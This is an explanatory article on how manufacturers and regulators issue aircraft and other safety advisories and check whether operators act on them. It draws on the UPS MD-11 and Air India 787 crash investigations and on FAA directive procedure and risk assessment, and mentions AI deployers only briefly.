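# How issuers of safety advisories check that operators have acted: aviation, vehicles, industrial plant and AI

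## What safety advisories are and what it means to act on one

A safety advisory is a notice about a known defect or hazard in equipment already in use. It recommends or requires action, so the term includes binding orders as well as advice. The issuer is whoever sends it, usually the manufacturer or a regulator. The operator is the organisation or person that runs or maintains the equipment and would have to act, such as an airline, the owner of a chemical plant or a driver with a recalled car. The remedy is the action itself, which may be an inspection, a repair, a new part or a software change.

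Issuers send advisories because they no longer control the equipment. A manufacturer that finds a weak bracket on its own assembly line can change every bracket itself, but after delivery it can only write to people, who decide whether the bracket gets changed. AI developers have this problem with only some models. They can alter a hosted model because it runs on their own servers, but they can only send advisories about copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The AI counterpart of an operator is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work.

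### How far each kind of notice binds

Aviation has a finely graded set of notices, and the mildest is the manufacturer's service letter, which usually just informs. Some letters only announce when the company will close for Christmas, according to the New Zealand CAA's *Aircraft service information*, a guide from that country's aviation regulator. Others warn of a maintenance problem, and an operator cannot tell which sort has arrived without reading it. A letter can also contain a recommendation with a gap in it. In 2011 Boeing wrote to operators of its MD-11 about an engine-mount bearing that investigators took up again after the crash of UPS Flight 2976 in 2025. The letter recommended a redesigned bearing whenever an operator found an old one unserviceable, but, as the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* points out, it did not prohibit fitting another of the old design. (The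 NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US air accidents.)

A service bulletin sets out specific work. Manufacturers label the bulletins they consider most serious "Alert", "Emergency" or "Mandatory", and a bulletin with any of these labels is called an alert service bulletin. The label often means that the manufacturer wants the regulator to step in. *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2023) explains that these labels alone have no legal force for a private owner.

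The owner of an Eclipse 500 light jet reported that an FAA field office wanted him to comply with five bulletins that the manufacturer had marked as mandatory or required. The agency's lawyers answered in a letter from the FAA (2015) that a manufacturer's calling a bulletin mandatory "does not make it so". An operator can have reasonable grounds for declining a bulletin. One of the five called for new engine fire-extinguisher canisters by the end of 2012, although the FAA-approved limit apparently allowed the old ones to stay in use until 2018. Complying would have meant discarding them after about 40 percent of their permitted life.

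The lawyers allowed for exceptions, because airlines and charter companies work under approved maintenance programmes, some of which oblige them to follow bulletins. New Zealand operators can bind themselves in the same way. The New Zealand CAA warns commercial operators that, even when they are not bound to follow a notice, they are expected under health and safety law to manage hazards they know about or should know about. After an accident, an operator that read the notice and recorded why it took another course is in a much better position than one that never dealt with the notice.

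Regulators also give non-binding advice. The FAA issues Special Airworthiness Information Bulletins for concerns it has not judged to be unsafe conditions. The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin* (2013) bars staff from using these bulletins to correct an unsafe condition on an aircraft with an approved type design, even as a stopgap while they draft an order. Staff may use them to ask operators to report voluntarily what their inspections find. Amateur-built aircraft have no approved type design, so the FAA issues only recommendations for them, even when a condition is unsafe.

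The order is the airworthiness directive, governed by eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Anyone who operates a product without meeting an applicable directive commits a new violation on every flight. The duty holds even if someone has since modified or repaired the affected area. An operator needs the FAA's approval to fix the problem by other means or at a later date. A directive's compliance time is the limit, in calendar time, flight hours or cycles (a cycle is normally one take-off and landing), within which operators must do the work. A terminating action is a permanent fix that ends the need for repeated inspections.

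A directive can also make a bulletin legally binding, depending on how the FAA cites it. The work becomes compulsory if the agency incorporates the bulletin by reference, but stays optional if the agency only mentions the bulletin as a source of further information, as the FAA (2014) explains in guidance for manufacturers.

Acting on a directive can take a lot of work. One directive covers about 427 Boeing 757s on the US register and requires inspections of certain reinforced repairs to the lower fuselage, some of which had cracked. The FAA estimates that the first inspections will take up to 263 hours of labour and cost up to $22,355 per aircraft (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *La FAA impose de nouvelles inspections structurelles sur quelque 427 Boeing 757*, 2026).

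In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must notify owners and offer a free repair. Federal law does not generally require private owners to accept the repair, so a recalled car can remain unrepaired for as long as it is in use.

Notices to industrial plants come in two main forms. Some only inform, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's information notices, which require no reply. Others, including the Commission's "bulletins", require a written answer, so a nuclear bulletin has more force than an aviation bulletin. Notices of this second kind oblige the plant only to answer, and any duty to do the work must come from a separate requirement.

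### From sending to lasting effect

Eight steps separate a notice from a safer machine. Someone has to send the notice, and someone responsible has to receive it, judge that it applies, decide what to do, carry out the work and record it. The work then has to be effective and still be in place later.

As an invented example, a manufacturer learns that a bracket holding a hydraulic line on 400 aircraft can crack. In a service bulletin, it tells operators to inspect the bracket every 100 flight hours and to replace it with a thicker one within 600 hours. The replacement is the terminating action.

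| Step | Aircraft | What happened on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | 400 | |
| Sent | 388 | The manufacturer had no current owner on file for 12 |
| Received | 360 | On 28, the email went to a junk folder or a former employee |
| Judged applicable | 342 | On 18, the operator's parts list named a different bracket, wrongly |
| Decided on | 290 | On 52, the operator declined or put the matter off |
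| Carried out | 268 | On 22, nobody replaced the bracket within 600 hours |
| Recorded as done | 272 | 260 of the 268, plus 12 on which mechanics had only inspected the old bracket |
| Effective | 255 | On 13 of the 268, the frame behind the bracket had already cracked |
| Still in place two years later | 247 | On 8, mechanics had since fitted an old bracket from stores |

A dispatch log shows only that the manufacturer sent the notice. Proof of receipt is a reply from a named person responsible for dealing with it. The New Zealand CAA tells operators to check manufacturers' websites regularly because emailed alerts get lost, and one of its inspectors often meets operators who have not looked at service information for years. Receipt can also matter in law. When a bulletin refers to another document, the FAA can enforce that part of the bulletin only if the affected operators have actual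 notice of the document, so it asks manufacturers to confirm that the operators have it.

The operator checks whether the notice applies by matching serial and part numbers against its own aircraft. This works as long as the records match what is on the aircraft. Le Journal de l'Aviation reports that some of the cracked repairs on the 757s were undocumented, so searching the files would not have found them. The 18 aircraft in the table drop out for a similar reason. Their operators read the notice and checked in good faith, but got the wrong answer about whether it applied.

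An operator can review an advisory carefully and still decide to do no work. UPS evaluated the MD-11 letters and concluded that it did not need to act, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). The evidence for this step is a dated decision with a reason, which also lets the next owner see why nobody did the work. A decision to go ahead proves only that the operator intended to do the work, since parts can arrive late and aircraft can miss their hangar slots.

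Then a mechanic has to do the job. At an airline, the engineering department usually rewrites the bulletin as an engineering order, its own instructions to the mechanic, and can introduce errors in doing so. The manufacturer's instructions may also be bad. Airlines for America's *ATA Spec 119 Continuous Monitoring of Maintenance Instructions* (2014) grew out of a concern that operators find manufacturers' instructions hard to carry out, or find it hard to verify that the work was done correctly. One precaution is to watch silently while a technician follows the order without help from the person who wrote it. The best evidence that someone has done the work is the new bracket, seen on the aircraft or in a photograph that identifies the aircraft.

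Records can overstate or understate what operators have done. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Management Process* (2011) warns operators not to confuse a status list, which shows whether each directive is open or closed, with a record of accomplishment, which describes the work and names the person who did it. In the bracket case, the status list shows 272 aircraft as finished, close to the true figure of 268, but it is wrong about 20 aircraft: 12 were closed without a new bracket, and 8 had a new bracket but no entry. Someone who read the full record for those 12 would find a description of an inspection and might notice the error. An empty logbook is also weak evidence that work was not done, since it shows only that nobody recorded any.

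Even a perfect record of compliance does not show whether the remedy works. On 13 aircraft, the mechanics followed the bulletin in full, but the frame had already cracked and the bulletin's instructions did not include inspecting it. Evidence of whether a remedy works has to come from later inspections and failures across the fleet.

Later maintenance can also undo the required work, as when a mechanic fixing something else removes the new bracket and refits whatever is in the stores. The AD ARC's *Summary Sheet*, from a joint working group of the FAA, Boeing and several airlines, calls for service instructions that operators can trace, so that routine maintenance does not accidentally undo work that a directive required. The FAA expects a product to keep meeting a directive's requirement after the first sign-off, and it tells operators to keep non-compliant spares off compliant aircraft.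 A record from two years ago cannot show that an aircraft still complies, so somebody has to check again.

No more than about 15 percent of the aircraft that reach any step in the table drop out there, which most managers would probably call tolerable. After two years, though, only 247 of the 400 aircraft, or 62 percent, have a sound new bracket on a sound frame. The completion rate, the share of affected units on which operators have carried out the remedy, is 268 out of 400, or 67 percent. A manufacturer working from the status lists would report 68 percent. It could report 76 percent, still from documented figures, if it counted only the aircraft whose operators received the notice.

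### Who can see which step

The manufacturer knows whom it wrote to, who replied, and how many new brackets it has sold. If it is the only supplier and has sold 310, at most 310 aircraft have one. Some of those brackets may still be in storage, and the manufacturer does not normally see the aircraft to check whether they have been fitted.

The operator sees its own assessment, decision, schedule and records, but often not the work itself, because it has hired a repair shop. The shop's mechanics inspect the bracket, and they may not know the reasoning behind the notice. Under US rules, the operator remains responsible even when a repair shop does the work. The regulator can ask for records and inspect aircraft, but it cannot watch all the work. An FAA inspector may attend an airline's planning meeting for a directive at the airline's invitation, but the FAA is explicit that the inspector does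 not approve the airline's decisions on how to comply.

Failures in service are the hardest to get a full picture of, because each operator sees only its own. US airlines must send the FAA service difficulty reports on certain defects, while manufacturers hear from customers who want help with a repair, so the FAA and the manufacturers receive different sets of reports. Investigators examining the MD-11 bearing found ten other failures in service. Aviation Week reported that seven had reached Boeing and four had reached the FAA, with two reaching both and one reaching neither. Either set of reports alone therefore left out at least three of the ten failures.

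An issuer can try to close some of these gaps with an effectiveness check, in which it contacts or inspects recipients to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. The strength of the evidence depends on what the checker examines. A phone call can test whether the operator received the notice and perhaps what it decided, while a request for paperwork tests the record. Suppose that, soon after the 600 hours are up, the bracket manufacturer picks 50 of the 272 "finished" aircraft at random and sends someone to look behind the panel. On average, the inspector will find about two with the old bracket, and there is roughly a one in twelve chance of finding none. The inspections cannot include the 12 aircraft whose owners the manufacturer could not trace, because those were not on the list it drew from.

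## Why operators leave advisories undone

In the bracket example, more aircraft drop out at the decision step than at any other, because operators decline or postpone the work. UPS twice had to decide whether to act on letters about the engine mounts of its MD-11 cargo jets, and both times it left its maintenance programme unchanged. On 4 November 2025 one of those jets, operating as UPS Flight 2976, lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville and crashed. The crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground, according to NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

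The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the Louisville crash. Its investigation was still open on the first anniversary, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*. Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026) says the final report might appear in late 2026 or early 2027. Until it does, the record consists of documents, sworn testimony and company filings. The companies have a good deal to lose, since a lawsuit against Boeing and others is under way.

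### The bearing and Boeing's judgment of it

Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a pylon attached to the wing at three points. At the rear point, two plates bolted together each end in a lug, a thick metal eye. A spherical bearing sits inside the two eyes, and a bolt through it fastens the lugs to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a ring, called the race, and it lets the joint move slightly so that both lugs share the load. Fatigue cracks started at a grease groove on the race's inner surface. On the aircraft that crashed, the cracks split the race in two, which loaded the lugs unevenly until both broke. In *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*, Rosenblatt recounts this sequence from the NTSB's presentation at its May 2026 hearing.

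Boeing first learned of a broken bearing race in 2002. Aviation Week reported that the break had bent one lug and left a gap of 0.032 inches between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing told the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the whole rear mount at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through its formal safety review, and the company no longer has its analysis of the case.

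In August 2007 FedEx reported a second broken race to the FAA. Boeing approved the repair, but nothing shows that it knew the old bearing had broken. A month later a repair shop working for another operator found a broken race together with a cracked lug. The crack was too deep to smooth out, so Boeing recommended a new mount.

This time Boeing held a formal review, and its safety board concluded that the failure was "not a safety issue". The board reasoned that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine. It also counted on routine maintenance to find a broken race. Mechanics were supposed to inspect the mount visually every 30 months, alternating between two kinds of inspection.

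The crash disproved the claim that one lug would hold, and the inspections on this aircraft were not being staggered. UPS's programme set both kinds of inspection at 72 months, and the repair contractor last completed them on this aircraft in 2021, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*. The aircraft had gone about four years without either inspection, although mechanics completed a lubrication task the month before the crash.

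The reasoning about crack growth also did not account for an actual crack in a lug. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that news of the crack never entered the process that Boeing and the FAA use to assess problems in service, and that the judgment might have been different if it had.

An older classification made it easier to judge a bearing failure as minor. When the MD-11 was certified, the lugs were classed as principal structural elements, parts whose fatigue failure could destroy the aircraft, but the bearing was not. An FAA witness quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* said the bearing should have been classed as one too, because its failure could weaken the lugs.

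Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had called failures of this race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 service bulletin. McDonnell Douglas designed the MD-11 and its predecessor, the DC-10, and Boeing bought the company in 1997. If Guzzetti has described the bulletin correctly, Boeing issued a mild assessment of the part after inheriting a severe one.

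### The letters of 2008 and 2011

Boeing chose to notify MD-11 operators by service letter in May 2008. The letter described only the September 2007 incident and left out the cracked lug. Boeing wrote that existing inspections "are sufficient" to detect a race that has broken completely.

Boeing received three more reports within nine months. One concerned a UPS aircraft, and Boeing treated that report as an extension of the 2007 case. On another operator's aircraft, the lugs had deformed and were 0.027 inches apart, but an electrical test found no cracks.

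Boeing revised the letter in February 2011 to report four race failures on three aircraft, all starting at the groove, but again did not mention damage to the lugs. According to the NTSB, Boeing concluded that a failure would not result in a "safety of flight condition". The letter also covered the manual's new check for a race that has "migrated". When a race splits, its halves can creep out of the lugs, so a mechanic who sees the bearing sticking out knows that the race has broken.

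Accounts differ on when operators heard about the redesigned bearing, which had no groove. Aviation Week reports that Boeing recommended it in 2008. Rosenblatt and a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) place it in the 2011 revision. The difference matters for judging UPS, because a plain recommendation in 2008 to install the new part would have required much more of the airline than a change to the manual.

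By 2011, Boeing had seen a bent lug, a cracked lug and a pair of lugs forced apart. An operator with both letters would have read that a ring inside the joint sometimes broke, that the manufacturer had studied the matter, and that the aircraft could fly safely with the ring broken.

### How the check dropped out of UPS's programme

UPS engineers reviewed both letters. After the first, they added Boeing's revisions to the maintenance manual. After the second they did nothing further.

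The manual describes how to do a job. A separate maintenance planning document lists which jobs are due and how often, and operators build their schedules from it. Boeing added the check for a migrated race to the manual but never to the planning document. UPS therefore had a written procedure for finding the fault, but the check was not in its schedule.

UPS took the unrevised planning document as a sign that Boeing wanted no extra work, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). Boeing responds that the manual and the planning document both contain recommendations that operators use to develop their own programmes. Both positions fit the rules, but neither company made the procedure a scheduled task, and each could reasonably expect the other to do so.

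The wording of Boeing's letter made its advice easier to leave undone. Chris Hentz, a vice president at the repair contractor ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, pointed to a sentence in which Boeing called the existing inspection intervals and requirements for the rear mount sufficient but also said that changes to the bearing inspection "were warranted". These statements can both be true if mechanics should inspect as often as before but look for something new. However, an engineer checking whether to change the schedule could stop reading after the first half of the sentence.

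The contractor's mechanics were the last people who could have caught the problem. According to Hentz, UPS required them to check the area for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. When investigators asked one of them about the 2011 letter, he said, "I have never heard of that until now". An airline would not normally expect mechanics to read a manufacturer's correspondence, and it would not have mattered that he hadn't seen the letter if his instructions had included the check.

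### The binding inspection moves further away

Separately from the letters, operators had a binding duty to inspect the lugs once an aircraft reached 19,900 cycles. They had to use advanced non-destructive methods, which can find cracks that the eye misses. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the threshold to 29,260 cycles for 104 structural elements, including the lugs. This would let airlines combine more of their major maintenance tasks and keep aircraft in service for longer. Boeing supported the request with a calculated fatigue life from the aircraft's certification, and the FAA approved the change.

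Races had been breaking much earlier than either figure. Teresa Konopka, a systems safety engineer who has worked at Boeing, lists five failures before the request in AVweb's *Guest Post*:

| Date of failure | Flight cycles |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 |
| August 2007 | 8,663 |
| September 2007 | 6,058 |
| October 2008 | 11,172 |
| February 2009 | 13,650 |

Her post conflicts with the hearing testimony on how Boeing classified the lugs, and it dates the request to 2015. But her figure for September 2007 matches Aviation Week's, and Homendy likewise said at the hearing that the failures came well before 19,900 cycles and that "seemingly no one looked" at them. An FAA witness answered that the agency relies on the applicant for the data behind such a request.

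The accident aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles. The original threshold would have required mechanics to examine its lugs by 19,900 cycles, but the new one allowed UPS to wait until 29,260.

After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and, according to Aviation Week, found fractured races on three. Rosenblatt more cautiously describes three races that had shifted out of place and might have fractured. AVweb also reported the same condition on a DC-10. Even by Rosenblatt's account, more than a tenth of UPS's MD-11s showed the sign that Boeing had added to the manual, and nobody had reported it before the crash.

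### Four accounts of the failure

Boeing maintains that it judged the 2008 report on the information it had then. Scott Hirsch, its director of fleet operations, told the hearing that he could not explain why his predecessors had sent only some of the failures for formal review, and that today all of them would have to go to the FAA. Boeing has since changed its review process and worked with the FAA to introduce a bearing that operators must replace every 4,000 cycles.

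UPS blames the information it received. David Springer, a senior director of engineering, said the letters made the problem sound "almost benign", according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps* (2026). The company also said it heard nothing from Boeing about bearing failures after 2011, although Konopka writes that Boeing learned of another deformed lug in 2017. Springer said UPS's inspections were adequate because they followed Boeing's planning document. He conceded that neither that document nor UPS's own programme would have led anyone to replace the race during routine work, and that it "would have flown to failure".

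This account is more persuasive about the lugs than about the bearing. UPS could not have known of damage to other airlines' lugs, but it knew that bearing races could break because one had broken on its own aircraft, and it had the procedure for finding a broken one. John DeLeeuw, an NTSB board member, said of the fractures reported before the crash, "We had something there, we just didn't do anything about it."

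ST Engineering's account is the simplest. Its mechanics did what the customer ordered, and the customer had ordered a check for corrosion.

The FAA acknowledged that it had misunderstood how the joint would fail. Its officials had believed that one lug could break while the other carried the load, and that the broken one would be easy to see. The agency had also received reports of only four of the ten earlier failures, although Tom Chapman, another NTSB board member, said it should have received all ten. Brian Knaup, who manages an FAA safety branch, told the hearing that four reports in 14 years would not have prompted the agency to look for a trend.

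The new check might not have saved the aircraft even if UPS had scheduled it. At UPS's interval, mechanics would have made the check in 2021 and not again until 2027, so it could have saved the aircraft only if the race had already split and shifted by 2021, which nobody has established. UPS argues that its records show no sign of a migrated race before the crash, and that witnesses at the hearing established that a race can break without moving visibly. Fitting the redesigned bearing would have removed the groove altogether and given the aircraft a much better chance. But by 2011 Boeing was recommending the new part only as a replacement for a bearing found unserviceable, and finding one depended on the check.

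### Air India Flight 171

Air India had also skipped a non-binding notice before one of its Boeing 787-8s crashed on 12 June 2025, five months before the Louisville crash. The aircraft crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 260 people. Seconds after take-off, the fuel control switches for the two engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff", about one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The crew moved both switches back, but the engines did not recover in time.

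The fuel switches on the Boeing 737 have a lock that prevents accidental movement. In 2018 the FAA issued Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin NM-18-33 after 737 operators reported switches installed with the lock disengaged. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) explains that the bulletin also covered other Boeing models, including the 787, and recommended that operators inspect the locks. The FAA had not judged the problem to be an unsafe condition.

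Air India did not carry out the inspections, and told investigators that they were "advisory and not mandatory", according to TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing*. The aircraft was up to date with all airworthiness directives, which are binding, and all alert service bulletins, which manufacturers issue for urgent work.

India's regulator ordered the inspections after the crash. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026) reported that Air India then checked the locks on its 787s and 737s and found no faults. This makes it less likely that the crashed aircraft had a faulty lock, but doesn't rule it out.

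The skipped inspection could have contributed to this crash only if the aircraft had a disengaged lock, the inspection could have found it, and the switches moved because of it. The investigators' preliminary report establishes none of these and does not explain why the switches moved. The maintenance records show no defect in the fuel switches since 2023. A disengaged lock only makes a switch easier to move, so something would still have had to move both switches, a second apart.

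In July 2026 a minister told India's parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel control switch, including its locking mechanism, had found nothing abnormal. This appeared to settle the question of the lock. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported it as a finding about the aircraft that crashed. *Indien* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, treated it as a development in the crash investigation.

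The minister's own explanation makes it doubtful that the switch came from the crashed aircraft. Goel (2026), in *No fuel switch defect found in AI-171 crash probe*, repeats that claim but also reports that the regulator ordered the examination as part of "continuing airworthiness checks" after a grounding in February 2026. Such checks are for aircraft that are meant to fly again, so the switch more likely came from another 787, grounded that February, than from the wreckage, although none of the three reports confirms either origin. If so, the result is not direct evidence about the locks on the crashed aircraft.

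The final report could clear this up. India's investigators told the Supreme Court in July 2026 that they expected to have a draft by October, and in early August aero.de noted that no full report had appeared.

Investigators who search the files after a crash can easily find a declined advisory that looks relevant. Suppose, as an invented example, that an airline declines one in five non-binding advisories, and that three such advisories concern the engine controls of a particular model. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the airline has declined at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Investigators would have the same chance of finding a declined advisory about the engine controls at any such airline, even one that had not had a crash.

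The MD-11 letters are much more closely connected to their accident, because in them Boeing described the part that broke. In the Air India case, the advisory and the crash may turn out to have only a subject in common. Whatever caused the crash, the airline's stated reason for skipping the work is still good evidence of why operators skip recommended work.

### The causes of inaction

These cases suggest several explanations, but the evidence for most of them is thin. It consists mainly of what people said after an accident, when they had reason to put the fault elsewhere. Investigators also start from aircraft that crashed and seldom study operators that read the same notice and did the work. FedEx also flew MD-11s, and Insurance Journal noted that it is unclear what other operators did differently. Human-factors researchers could gather better evidence by surveying how maintenance departments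 sort their notices, or by comparing how often operators carry out similar work when the notice is sent as a letter rather than an alert bulletin.

The best documented cause is the loss of information between engineers, planners and mechanics, because the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's account of their motives. The procedure was in the manual but not in the planning document, and the contractor says its instructions covered only corrosion. Anyone can check the manual and the planning document. A single case cannot show how often this happens. The three UPS aircraft with displaced races suggest that the gap affected the whole fleet, but they all belonged to one airline with one programme.

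UPS's main explanation for not acting is that Boeing described the problem as mild, and the documents, though limited, support this. Boeing sent a letter when it could have sent a bulletin, and wrote that a failure would not endanger the flight. UPS cited that judgment for both of its decisions. But UPS had a motive to stress it, and might have responded the same way to a sterner warning. Guzzetti found Boeing's choice of words in 2011 surprising, but also questioned how UPS had handled the information it received.

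The stated severity of a failure affects whether an operator thinks the work is worth doing. Suppose an operator has 20 aircraft with the cracking bracket from the earlier example, and inspecting them costs $15,000 each, or $300,000 in all. Each bracket has a 1 in 200 chance of failing over the next five years, so the operator can expect 0.1 failures. If the manufacturer writes that a failure means a leak and a diverted flight costing $150,000, the inspections would prevent an expected loss of at most $15,000, and declining looks sensible. If the manufacturer writes that a failure can destroy a $100 million aircraft, the expected loss is $10 million, not counting loss of life. An operator that relies on a wrong severity statement can therefore make a disastrous decision even if its arithmetic is correct.

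The missing evidence about the lugs may therefore have mattered more than the label. An engineer who read that a broken race had cracked a lug could have questioned Boeing's conclusion without waiting for Boeing to change it. Shannon Deckard, who directs quality assurance at UPS, testified that knowing this would have made the company more concerned. Nobody can test that claim, since UPS never had the information. But Violette said much the same about the FAA's process, and the FAA had no stake in excusing UPS.

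The explanation that mixed instructions lead operators to leave advisories undone has some support from outside this case, in the complaints about manufacturers' instructions that led to ATA Spec 119. Within the case, UPS and ST Engineering both complained about the sentence in Boeing's letter on sufficient intervals and warranted changes. Since they disagree about much else, their agreement is some evidence for this explanation, although both also benefit from blaming Boeing.

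Air India said it had not acted on its advisory because the advisory was not binding. That reason explains less at UPS. The airline adopted the manual revisions although they were not mandatory, so it did not ignore advice merely because it was optional. The one binding inspection did not help, because the FAA had agreed that it could wait until 29,260 cycles, and the failure came before then.

Cost and downtime are plausible reasons for leaving advisories undone, but there is little direct evidence for them. According to Insurance Journal, the bearings sit so deep in the mount that mechanics can hardly inspect them properly without removing the engine. Boeing asked for the later threshold partly to reduce downtime, but UPS has not said that expense influenced its own reviews. A company facing questions about 15 deaths would be unlikely to volunteer that. Removing an engine is also risky.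 In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed after maintenance workers damaged the aircraft while refitting the engine with a forklift. According to Guzzetti, the airline had removed the engine to inspect this same kind of bearing. An operator may therefore hesitate over an invasive inspection for safety reasons as well as financial ones.

Of the possible causes, the number of notices operators receive has the weakest evidence. The figures from the hearing count reports sent to the FAA, not notices sent to operators. Knaup said that Boeing aircraft generate more than 20,000 service difficulty reports a year, and that about 100 reports of smoke in a cockpit would be enough to start an analysis. At that rate, four bearing reports in 14 years amount to one in 70,000, and inconsistent part names and codes made them even harder to search for. This explains how the FAA could miss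 the pattern and so have no reason to consider an order. The figures do not show that UPS's engineers were overwhelmed by notices, and the engineers found and read both letters and recorded a decision each time.

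## Choosing between advice and an order, and setting a deadline

UPS and Air India did not have to act on their notices because no regulator had made them binding. A regulator can require action by issuing an airworthiness directive, but only if the problem meets a two-part legal test. Under Part 39 (eCFR), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same design probably have it or will develop it.

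Part 39 sets no numerical threshold for "unsafe", so FAA engineers have to judge what qualifies. The second half of the test excludes one-off damage. According to a draft revision of the *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, the FAA's staff guidance, a single aircraft is unsafe if a mechanic drills through its spar, but the FAA deals with it by means other than an airworthiness directive.

The test also allows the FAA to act before anything has gone wrong on a particular model. In August 2026 it ordered inspections of 471 Boeing 737 MAX jets for cracks in the bear straps, metal sheets that reinforce the fuselage around doors and emergency exits. Nobody had found such a crack on a MAX. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the cracks had appeared on older 737s, and that the FAA considered the MAX susceptible because Boeing designs and builds it similarly.

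Manufacturers sometimes assure the FAA that every affected aircraft already has the remedy. Under the manual, staff should not accept this as a reason to skip the directive, because the unsafe design would still be approved and a mechanic could later refit the old part, as happened on eight aircraft in the bracket example.

Few reported problems end in an order. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its formal safety programme, according to testimony at the UPS hearing reported by Aviation Week. About half are classed as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives. By that count, at most one in 20 potential safety issues leads to a directive, though the true share is probably somewhat higher because several reports can concern the same defect and end in a single directive. Still, most potential safety issues end in a bulletin, a letter or no notice at all.

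### From a proposal to a binding rule

A directive is a federal regulation, so the FAA normally has to propose it publicly first. An engineer fills in a worksheet describing the defect and the remedy, and several managers sign it. The agency then publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, and accepts comments for at least 30 days. After considering the comments, it issues the final rule, withdraws the proposal or publishes a revised one for further comment.

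Under this procedure, the FAA can extend a proposed deadline more easily than it can shorten one. According to the manual, a compliance time shorter than the one proposed goes beyond what the public could comment on, so the FAA would have to reopen the comment period. A longer time adds no burden, and the agency can normally grant it in the final rule.

The FAA has two faster routes. If the work has to be done sooner than the comment process would allow, the FAA can adopt a rule immediately and take comments afterwards. If the work cannot wait for publication, the FAA sends an emergency directive directly to owners and operators. An emergency directive binds only those who receive it, so the FAA must publish the same text within 30 days to bind everyone else. According to the FAA's public web page *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency asks for comments when it publishes that text.

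The manual has rules to keep staff from overusing these routes. Staff may not artificially shorten a compliance time to avoid the comment period, or use their own heavy workload or poor planning as a justification. An urgent order also can't include a remedy that could safely wait. Suppose operators must inspect the cracking bracket within ten days but could safely take two years to replace it. The FAA can order the inspection at once, but it has to propose the replacement in the usual way.

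The compliance time usually has two parts, a threshold and a grace period. The threshold is the point in an aircraft's life by which the work must be done. In the manual's example, fatigue cracks have appeared at 10,000 landings, so an engineer might require the first inspection before 5,000. Aircraft already past the threshold get a grace period, because otherwise the order would ground them the day it took effect. The engineer sets this period by weighing the urgency against the supply of parts and the airlines' maintenance schedules. If parts will not arrive soon enough to keep the risk acceptable, the manual requires the aircraft to be grounded.

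### How the FAA estimates the risk

For large aircraft, FAA engineers calculate risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The agency released a draft handbook for comment in 2025, according to MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts (*FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, 2025). The draft would replace a handbook from 2011.

The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* multiplies seven inputs when a part is equally likely to fail at any age. Its worked example concerns an imaginary 74-seat airliner. Capacitors in the entertainment system's control unit have short-circuited nine times, and once the heat burned through the unit's case.

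| Input | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Rate at which the defect occurs | 9 times in 8.64 million flight hours |
| U | Hours each aircraft flies per day | 2.1 |
| Σ | Aircraft in service, on average | 335 |
| T | Days until the fleet retires | 12,053 (33 years) |
| CP | Chance that one occurrence leads to the accident | 0.005 |
| FIR | Deaths per person aboard in such accidents | 0.68 |
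| EO | People aboard | 78 |

The first four inputs give the expected number of short circuits, about 8.8 over the life of the fleet. Multiplying this by CP gives 0.044 expected crashes, and multiplying that by FIR and EO would give the expected deaths. For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out EO and calls the result "weighted events", which is 0.03 here.

The FAA compares that result with a fleet guideline of 0.02 weighted events, or three deaths for larger aircraft. A separate guideline for individual passengers is a one-in-ten-million chance of being killed per flight hour. The risk from the short circuits is well below the individual guideline but above the fleet guideline, so the handbook concludes that a directive appears warranted. The guidelines do not bind the FAA board that makes the decision, which may also consider other factors and its confidence in the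 numbers.

The result in this example depends almost entirely on CP, which is partly a guess. In the record, one short circuit in nine burned through the case. But the engineer estimated that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine such fires in ten would bring down the aircraft. If one burn-through in 40 started a fire instead, the result would be 0.015, which is under the guideline.

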